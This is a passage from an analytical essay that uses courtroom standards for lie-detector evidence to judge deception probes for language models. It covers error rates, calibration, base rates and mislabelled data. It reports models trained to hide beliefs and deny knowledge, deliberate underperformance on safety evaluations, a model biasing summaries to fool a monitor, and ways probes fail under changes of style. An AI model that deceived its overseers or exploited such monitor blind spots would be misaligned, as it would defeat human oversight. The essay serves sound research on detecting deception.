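The study also depends on how deception is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count the flat-earther's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say and because a user would see the same false content either way. Others consider it a mistake to flag role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions often flag innocuous fiction and role-play as deceptive. A developer who does not say beforehand whether role-play counts as deception can present either result as a success.

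### The truth or the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how the choice of training examples can make a probe's score ambiguous. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained one version with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

A researcher might train a truth probe on the conversations with allies, where the model is honest. But in those conversations the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals they are always opposite. Any score that ranks the cases correctly for one of them therefore ranks them wrongly for the other, and the two AUROCs must add up to 1:

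AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

On conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer and 0.006 for the truth. Probes that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. From the 0.006 alone, an auditor might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. However, the probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, which an auditor of a model not yet caught lying might not have.

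In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two truth probes that the usual accuracy check could not have distinguished, because both were perfectly accurate on fresh ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The game is simple, with one-character answers and a secret that the prompt usually states outright, so the numbers may not carry over to longer deception. But the ambiguity can arise wherever the training data never separates two properties.

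### What interventions prove and where they mislead

A successful intervention shows that a direction *can* influence behaviour, which a good probe does not guarantee. When Jayabahu added the direction from a probe that recovered the truth perfectly to the reward-trained model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a version that lied because of its instructions, the ally-trained direction had the larger effect on answers, although it was a much worse guide to the truth. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

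A large intervention may create activations that no ordinary text produces, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In one model, Jayabahu's truth direction made more answers truthful, but only when the intervention was more than twice the typical size of the activations.

Removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction. Sharkey and colleagues describe "backup" behaviour, where other parts of a network compensate for a missing one. A component that the network normally relies on may then look unnecessary.

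An intervention may also work for reasons unrelated to the claim. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose that the model has a direction g that separates "man" from "woman", and an unrelated direction n that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A researcher looking for a gender-to-verb feature might find the direction halfway between them, v = (g + n)/√2. Let x be the activations for "The man next to the counter" and y those for "The woman next to the counter", and suppose they differ only in gender, so that y − x = dg for some number d. Replacing the part of x along v with the part of y along v gives:

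x′ = x + ((y − x)·v) v = x + (d/2)(g + n)

The replacement moves the activations by d/2 along n, even though the two sentences did not differ along n. If the push is large enough, the verb changes from "is" to "are". The experiment then seems to confirm that gender controls the verb, but the researcher's choice of v created the connection.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in a real model by training a slightly more flexible version of this search. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B for a much more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. They could change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 by replacing the supposed "carry" value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry. But the model's accuracy seemed to depend very little on this feature. Removing it lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing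 random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.1% on average.

Backup components could also explain the small drop, which the researchers accept is not conclusive. A proponent can always offer this explanation when a feature turns out to be unnecessary, which makes the original claim hard to refute. To keep the claim testable, the proponent should identify the backup and predict that removing it along with the feature will damage the model's performance.

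### When many explanations fit

Several explanations may pass even if every test works as intended. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, and accept either case.

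The researchers searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The numbers were much larger in slightly wider networks.

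One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts or controls behaviour. That is enough for some claims. "Removing this component stops the false answers on these prompts" can be true however many other explanations exist. But if the claim is that the model reaches its answer by deciding to deceive, a rival account of the same behaviour might involve no such decision. Another reply is to apply stricter criteria, or several independent ones. Méloux and colleagues discuss both options, but found that simply preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one. They also accept that large language models may not have the problem to the same degree. It is fair to ask anyone who relies on that possibility for evidence, especially since Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 small disagreed so often.

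### When any explanation fits

A more serious problem arises if the method would have confirmed any explanation. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map that links its steps to the network's activations. They then change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and see whether the outputs agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it.

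They also tried this in practice, on a name-completion task like Mahale's. Using a flexible enough map, they matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The map itself could supply what the models lacked. A perfect score from such a method cannot count as evidence, because no result could have gone against the hypothesis.

One remedy is to restrict the map in advance, usually to linear functions. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so the hypothesis could fail under that restriction. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Linear maps can also find connections that the model doesn't use, as the gender-to-verb feature shows.

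Testing on new cases is a better safeguard. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, even the flexible map did badly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the approach partly by arguing that generalisation and prediction should guide the choice between explanations. The paper also adopts a demanding standard for saying that something inside a system represents a property. The internal component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong.

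Suppose an algorithm describes a network well except for one input, where the network gives the wrong answer. A researcher could treat this as an error by the network or rewrite the algorithm to include the exception. The rewritten version fits perfectly, but if researchers make such a change after every surprise, no result can prove their description wrong.

### Popper, the judges and AI reviewers

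The Supreme Court took its emphasis on testing partly from Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In his partial dissent, Rehnquist wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by this. The philosopher Susan Haack criticized the Court's use of Popper in more detail in *Trial and Error* (2005). Popper was trying to separate science from non-science, whereas a judge needs to separate reliable testimony from unreliable. Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory probable or reliable, so his philosophy is an odd basis for a reliability standard. The Court cited him alongside Carl Hempel, who did think evidence could confirm a theory.

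Haack is right that being refutable is no sign of being reliable, as the green-cheese prediction shows. But Popper also insisted that a test should put the theory at risk, and a court or auditor can adopt that idea without the rest of his philosophy. The older lie detectors seemed to work until someone tested them this way.

Many judges may not have understood falsifiability well enough to apply it. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. The survey is old and did not cover federal judges, whom Daubert binds.

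Nobody appears to have run a similar survey of AI auditors. They would probably do better on the definitions, since many have technical training, but this might help less than one would hope. Specialists built all eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, and every one failed at least one check. Expertise could not have revealed which of Jayabahu's two perfectly validated probes would fail with rivals, because that took another experiment. Before such an experiment, an auditor should ask the developer to write down which result would make it withdraw the claim.

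## Known error rate: what a probe's accuracy figures mean

The third Daubert factor is a technique's "known or potential rate of error". The wording refers to a single rate, but a lie detector can err in two ways, by missing a lie or by flagging a true statement as false. *More on Semrau* praises the Sixth Circuit for recognising that such a test needs two error rates, though it adds that the opinion could have been clearer about which was which.

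A single accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, so it depends on the proportion of guilty and innocent people tested. The scans in the sabotage study by Kozel and colleagues were right 58% of the time with nine saboteurs and fifteen innocent people. With fifteen saboteurs and nine innocent people, they would have been right 75% of the time at the same two error rates. When deception is rare, accuracy is almost meaningless, because if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a program that calls every response honest is 99.9% accurate.

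Averaging the success rates for liars and truth-tellers removes the effect of how many of each were tested, but it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, cite a review of polygraph research that put the true positive rate at 59% and the false positive rate at 8%. That gives an average success rate of about 75%. The average for the sabotage scans is similar, at 67%, but their main error was flagging innocent people, while the polygraph's was missing liars.

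Both rates also change with the threshold and the cases. Langleben and Moriarty report that the National Academy of Sciences estimated polygraphs to be about 75% accurate, but that the figure can range from 55% to 99% depending on the setting, the questions, the operator and the rules for classifying responses. An error rate is therefore hard to use unless it comes with a threshold, a description of the test cases and a margin of error.

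In United States v. Baines (2009), an appeals court accepted fingerprint analysis with a reported error rate of one in 11 million, although nobody knew the rate in real cases. Pham cited that decision in his report for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee. He added that brain-scan lie detection might one day be admissible even if nobody could measure its real-world error rate.

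### What one result is worth

The two error rates describe how a test treats known liars and known truth-tellers. Someone who receives a result has the opposite problem, since they know what the test showed and want to know whether the person lied. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are deceptive. If p is the share of all cases that are deceptive (the base rate), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then:

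positive predictive value = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose a government agency gives the polygraph to 10,000 employees, of whom 100 have leaked secrets and deny it. At the rates above, the test flags 59 of the leakers and 792 of the 9,900 innocent employees. Only 59 of the 851 people flagged are leakers, a predictive value of 6.9%, and the other 41 leakers pass. Langleben and Moriarty likewise point out that most people flagged in real employee screening are probably innocent.

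The predictive value changes whenever the base rate does. The likelihood ratio avoids this by measuring only how far a result should move someone's opinion:

likelihood ratio of a flag = TPR / FPR

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A flag from this polygraph has a likelihood ratio of 0.59/0.08, or about 7.4. If one employee in 100 is a leaker, the odds start at 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 7.4 to 99, which is again a probability of 6.9%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.41/0.92, or about 0.45, so it cuts the odds of lying by a little more than half.

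Langleben and Moriarty argue that a "known error rate" under Daubert must include predictive power in the relevant population. They are right that nobody can interpret a flag without some idea of the base rate. But an expert who gave a base rate in a criminal trial would be telling the jury how likely defendants are to lie, and no developer knows how often its model deceives people. It seems more realistic to ask the proponent for the false positive and false negative rates, and for predictive values at several plausible base rates.

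### Semrau's 6% reworked

Laken had claimed that a "deceptive" result was right only 6% of the time. Stranch understood the testimony to mean that the scan recognised just 6% of truthful people and called the other 94% deceptive. On that reading, even if every liar failed too, the likelihood ratio of a failed scan would be 1/0.94, or about 1.06. A failed scan would then raise a juror's estimate of the probability that Semrau was lying from 50% to at most 51.5%, or from 80% to at most 81%.

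Laken's claim would lower the first juror's estimate that the person was lying from 50% to 6%. That would require truthful people to fail the scan about sixteen times as often as liars. If 94% of truthful people failed, only 6% of liars could, but all nine liars in the sabotage study failed. Laken had a reason to call a failed scan almost worthless, but a worthless result would leave the juror at 50%, and his wording instead made it strong evidence of honesty.

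The two 6% figures could both be true only if about 5.7% of the people who took the test were lying. Yarkoni, who tentatively read the 6% as a predictive value, noticed this was odd. People accused of serious fraud probably lie fairly often, so a predictive value that low would suggest a badly miscalibrated test.

If the 6% described only Semrau's own score, the limit of 1.06 applies to scoring at least as badly as he did, and his exact score might have meant something different. To find out, we would need to know how often liars and truthful people each get that exact score, which a study with nine liars could not show.

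### The Apollo deception probe

The published figures for AI probes can look far better than those for brain scans. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B for Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The tests were meant to be more realistic than the training data, and included one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

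The probe tested by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They called such probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat. An honest answer about a suspicious share purchase is harder to classify, and the researchers suspected that their probe partly detected text related to deception, even when the text was honest. If the probe flagged 5% of honest answers in such conversations, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 95 to 19.

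### The calibration correction

For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt Apollo's probe at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They could reproduce the published performance only by following Apollo's released code where it appeared to differ from Apollo's description of the method.

The probe scores each token, or small piece of text, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold for flagging 1% of ordinary responses should be the level that 1% of their averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the level that 1% of the token scores exceeded.

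Suppose a researcher calibrates the probe on 95 long responses of 200 tokens each, which score close to 0, and five short responses of five tokens each, which score 0.9. The short responses supply only 25 of the 19,025 tokens, about 0.13%, so the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed is close to 0. All five short responses are above it, so the real false positive rate is at least 5% of responses.

When Cooney and colleagues calibrated the threshold by response, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must therefore have been too low, so it probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction covers only that test set, and detection of insider trading or deliberate underperformance may have changed by more or less. The AUROCs could not have revealed the problem, because they do not depend on a threshold. According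 to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo researchers had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter how much the probe caught.

### Flags and clean readings

Suppose a company runs the probe on a million responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and the false positive rate really is 1%. The first column uses 95%, the bottom of the published range.

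| | Published rate (95%) | Corrected rate (73.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses flagged | 950 | 732 |
| Deceptive responses missed | 50 | 268 |
| Honest responses flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| A flag multiplies the odds of deception by | 95 | 73 |
| A clean reading divides the odds of deception by | about 20 | 3.7 |

(The 96% originally reported for the role-playing set would give 8.8% and about 25.)

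The correction makes little difference to someone who follows up flags. More than nine in ten flags are false alarms with or without it, because honest responses are so much more common than deceptive ones. The probe is still useful to reviewers, who could find most of the deceptive responses by reading about 11,000 responses instead of a million.

The correction makes an unflagged response much weaker evidence of honesty. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on the share of deceptive responses the probe misses, which rises from 5% to 26.8%. Suppose an auditor thinks a response is as likely to be deceptive as honest, and the probe does not flag it. The chance that it is deceptive falls to 4.8% at the published miss rate, but only to 21% at the corrected rate.

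Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that match these two uses. The weaker hope is that a detector can help as one auditing tool among several, which requires only a moderate signal. The stronger is that it can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They sketch an argument for such a claim that starts from the detector's miss rate and adds assumptions about whether that rate will hold once the model is in use. They consider the stronger hope well out of reach, partly because detectors did much worse on models trained to lie. A developer who cites clean probe readings as evidence of safety should report the miss rate first, though most summaries give more prominence to the 1% false positive rate.

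### How many test cases a rate needs

A detector that misses a share r of all lies will still catch n independent lies in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score, which is close to 3/n for large n. For the nine saboteurs, the exact figure is 28%. If the scan really missed 28% of liars and recognised 33% of truthful people, a pass would multiply the odds of lying by 0.85. A pass might therefore give a jury almost no evidence of honesty, even though the scan caught all nine saboteurs.

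To support a miss rate below 1%, a developer needs to test the probe on about 300 lies with no misses, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. By the same arithmetic, supporting the fingerprint error rate in Baines would take about 33 million comparisons without a mistake.

Estimating a rate above zero precisely also takes a large sample. If the 73.2% figure came from 100 deceptive responses, its margin of error would be about 9 percentage points in either direction, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. The threshold is also uncertain. If a developer uses 1,000 ordinary responses to set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the threshold depends on the ten highest-scoring responses.

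More test cases do not help if the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. It counted a model's wrong answer as a lie if the model had answered correctly under harmless wording. They used a second model to check the official answers, and its answer differed from the official one in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest cases. The second model may have made mistakes, and the researchers were unsure how much any mislabeling affected published results. But if a third of the "lies" in a test are actually honest answers, a perfect detector will seem to miss a third of the lies.

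The arithmetic above also assumes that each case is a separate chance to fail. Cooney and colleagues built a test set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. That makes roughly 2,500 lies, or 39 per prompt. If something about one prompt confuses a probe, it may miss all 39. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

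effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. If ρ is 0, the 2,500 lies are equivalent to 2,500 independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 520, and if ρ is 1, to only 64. In that last case, a perfect score would support a miss rate below 4.6%, compared with 0.12% if the errors were independent.

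The same problem affects an auditor who takes several readings from one model. Suppose the auditor asks a question in ten wordings and the probe flags none of the answers. At the corrected rate, each clean reading divides the odds of deception by 3.7, so ten independent readings would divide them by about 470,000. But if the probe misses the lie because of something all ten answers share, such as the topic or a role the model is playing, the ten readings may provide little more evidence than one. The auditor can check this by running the probe on known lies, each in ten wordings, and counting how often it misses all ten.

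## From the laboratory to real use: brain scans and deception probes

An error rate describes only the cases in the test, however carefully it was measured. Laken measured his error rate on staged thefts and wanted a jury to apply it to years of alleged fraud. Apollo's deception probe likewise got its near-perfect scores on scenarios that researchers wrote, but the people who might rely on it worry about models that deceive their developers for their own reasons.

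### The argument against staged lies

The Sixth Circuit's objection to Laken's error rates amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Researchers measured the method's error rates on staged lies.
2. Real lies differ from staged ones in ways that may change the signal the method relies on.
3. Nobody has measured the method's error rates on real lies.

So nobody knows the error rate in real use. It could even be lower than the laboratory rate, for example if fear of prison makes lies easier to detect. But the proponent has to show that the method is reliable, and an unknown error rate doesn't help with that.

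Every test differs from real use in some way, so the argument depends mostly on whether the differences matter. If any difference were enough to disqualify a test, no laboratory result would count. The laboratories that checked STRmix also used samples they had made, but a volunteer's DNA has the same chemistry as a suspect's, and a laboratory can imitate an old or damaged sample. A lie detector measures how a brain or a model responds to a situation, and the laboratory changes that situation.

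Both research teams accepted this. In a passage Stranch quoted, the sabotage study described a balance between ethics, the need to know for certain who was lying, and a realistic scenario with enough at stake. A more realistic lie usually makes it harder to be certain who is lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that anyone reading a full transcript could generally see that their models were being deceptive. They said their experiments validated probes only in simpler settings than those that ultimately worried them.

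### How real lies differ

Semrau had far more at stake than Laken's volunteers. This difference may not carry over to models, which have no obvious equivalent of the fear of prison. The closest counterpart is a lie that protects a goal the model has acquired, and researchers have hardly any known examples of such lies to test a probe on.

Semrau's alleged lie was also years old. Laken accepted that a scan shows only whether people believe what they are saying during the test, not their state of mind when the events took place. A man who had gradually persuaded himself that his billing was proper could therefore pass without lying. Similarly, when developers train a model to give a false answer, they may teach it to conceal what it believes, or they may replace the belief.

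A display in the scanner told Semrau when to lie. Researchers usually produce training data for deception probes the same way, by telling the model to lie, although someone who lies on command is not deceiving the person who gave the command. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, probes trained on spontaneous lies were almost perfectly accurate on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies did worse on spontaneous ones, and one kind of probe did no better than chance. Developers need probes to transfer in this second direction, from instructed lies in the laboratory to spontaneous lies in real use.

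Sometimes a probe transfers well only because the new test resembles its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes trained on pairs in which the answer was identical and only the prompt made it honest or deceptive. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new dataset built the same way. On a role-playing dataset, where the answers differed, the best AUROC was 0.706. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that false positive rates could rise to impractical levels when a detector's training data did not match the data it was used on.

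### Why nobody has the right labels

Measuring an error rate in real use requires a reliable way to tell which statements were lies, which is what a lie detector is supposed to provide. Laken himself told the court that the difficulty with lie detection is establishing the "real world baseline truth".

A confession may not settle the matter for a model the way it sometimes does for a person. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have, such as fabricating citations, it confessed to each one on 17.5% to 20% of the questions.

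In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress on deception detection. They focus on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three ways a label can be wrong.

The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without considering what its owner will believe. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the other players will believe. One test is to change what the audience seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly not fooled, it is probably acting out of habit.

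AI cases can be harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitor, but it is unclear whether the model planned it or had just learned a habit.

The model may also be role-playing. One prompt in MASK, a test of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests it treated the exercise as fiction, but MASK's labelling would count the reply as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often named AI researchers. The insider-trading scenario that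 Apollo used has the same problem, because its prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which looks like a lie because it normally says it is Gemini. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim, whereas telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its MASK character. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so obedience seems an unlikely explanation. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, a probe that classifies the claim as honest is correct, and the claim was mislabeled as a lie.

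These doubts are harder to resolve for models than for animals. If we know what an animal wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. Biologists can safely assume that a hungry animal wants food, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And in an ordinary conversation a model only produces text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its words.

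### Workarounds

Smith and colleagues go through five ways around the labelling problem and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

Researchers can ignore intent and look for any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But this definition still depends on what the model believes, so the doubts about role-play and changed beliefs remain.

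Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a written plan to mislead the user is about the clearest label of deception available. However, this approach labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector could score perfectly on such labels and still miss every unwritten lie. Smith and colleagues expect more capable models to need written reasoning less.

Another idea is to give a model a known false belief by training it on many invented documents that treat the belief as fact. In the cited studies, this works only some of the time. Determining whether it worked requires the same checks as determining what any other model believes.

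Researchers can also study deception that occurs in real work. Real cases usually have more competing explanations than staged ones, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. That looks less likely now, since von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute as a case of a model manipulating real people to advance its objectives. Researchers would need many more such incidents to measure an error rate.

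The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work. They object that nobody could currently show that it had worked, and a company would want to know before delaying a launch because of a detector's warning.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to supply the missing labels. They trained 13 model organisms, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour, from two versions of the open model Qwen. For each organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions with that prompt in place, and had another model make small corrections to the answers. They then trained the model on the corrected answers without the prompt.

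One organism treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". Asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, then answered that it had no information about this.

The researchers threw out any answer whose written reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They also checked that the beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. The organisms with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. Some of the tasks didn't require the belief, so even a perfect organism would have scored below 100%. In seven earlier families of organisms, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying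 about.

They then tested four detectors, three of which read activations or output probabilities. The table shows the median balanced accuracy of those three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
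| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Yes and no probabilities on 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fall is large in practical terms. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the Apollo probe also flagged 1% of the honest answers here, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. The absence of a flag would then reduce the odds of a lie by a factor of only 1.04, which is almost no evidence of honesty. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carried some information that was lost at this threshold. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled answers of the same kind.

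The training explains only part of the detectors' low scores. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the gender secret in a prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again close to chance, so those two detectors seem to fail on this style of lie however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained organisms probably comes from the training.

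A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the whole transcript including the reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their method favoured this detector, because they included only lies that showed in the written reasoning, which it could read. They describe this as a form of circularity, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. The sabotage study had a similar bias, since it left out people on whom a simpler scan had failed.

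The organisms may also be easier to detect than a genuinely deceptive model, because their training data came from prompted models. Since all 13 come from two closely related models, the size of the fall may differ in other models.

### Liars' Bench and changes of style

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when given no reason to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions perform near chance on most of the datasets at the usual 1% threshold.

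*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the hardest dataset, in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a question. On Llama 3.3 70B, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Reading a middle layer instead improved the ranking, but the probe still flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold.

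A lie and an honest answer can use exactly the same words. Al Zami and colleagues picked out 190 responses from Llama that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built by comparing deceptive and honest role-played characters did no better on these responses than random directions in the activations. The researchers then built a direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions that nobody could. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This is an advance because nobody could tell these responses apart by reading the transcript. But across the benchmark, none of the six detectors they tested at a strict threshold caught half of the lies on any model.

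Bad labels may explain some of these failures. In one dataset the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, which resembles telling Gemini that it is Qwen. Cooney and colleagues also doubted that roughly a third of the supposed lies in a dataset of hazardous questions were really lies. But bad labels are unlikely to explain all the failures. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six types of probe on four of the datasets and found average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48. When they trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the average was 0.93. The activations therefore contained something that matched the labels, which the probes trained on other data did not detect.

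An independent replication posted on an online forum found the same pattern in Apollo's own datasets, using five models much smaller than Apollo's. Probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets. All five probes trained on role-playing ranked deliberate underperformance backwards. Reversing their scores would have fixed this, but nobody could know to do so without labelled examples. One weakness of the replication is that the small models read answers written by Apollo's larger model.

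Even a change in writing style can make a deception probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. A probe that depends on style has much the same limitation as a brain scan that works only on people who deny stealing a watch.

### How much of the loss researchers can recover

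Kumar also provides the best reply to this evidence. Probes trained on a wider range of styles had average AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was narrow, not because of a flaw in probes as such. The role-play results of von Klinski and colleagues are consistent with this conclusion, since their new probe did well after they added prompts that demanded wrong answers.

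Another fix keeps the training data unchanged and restricts what the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* starts from principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes that used only a small subset of these components did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. So a suitable subset exists, but an auditor still has to find it. When a language model chose components by reading the examples that activated them most and least, the resulting probes closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

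More varied training data does not always improve a deception probe. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) and tested it on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains on some models and losses on others.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model could learn a single false answer by reflex, but would probably need to represent the truth it is hiding to keep up a consistent story across many situations. If so, strategic lies might be easier to detect than the staged ones. Smith and colleagues are less sure that all deception shares an internal signal. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without representing that attack internally,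 because each move comes from a general search. The FAR.AI team itself calls generalisation under-explored.

Probes for other purposes show what a solution might look like. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing misuse probes performed poorly on conversations much longer than those in training, and designed new ones that handled them. But people can usually recognize a request for help with a cyberattack, so researchers can label examples from real use and keep correcting the probe. They have few such examples of strategic deception, and wider training data covers only the differences that somebody thought to include.

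### How far copying a model helps

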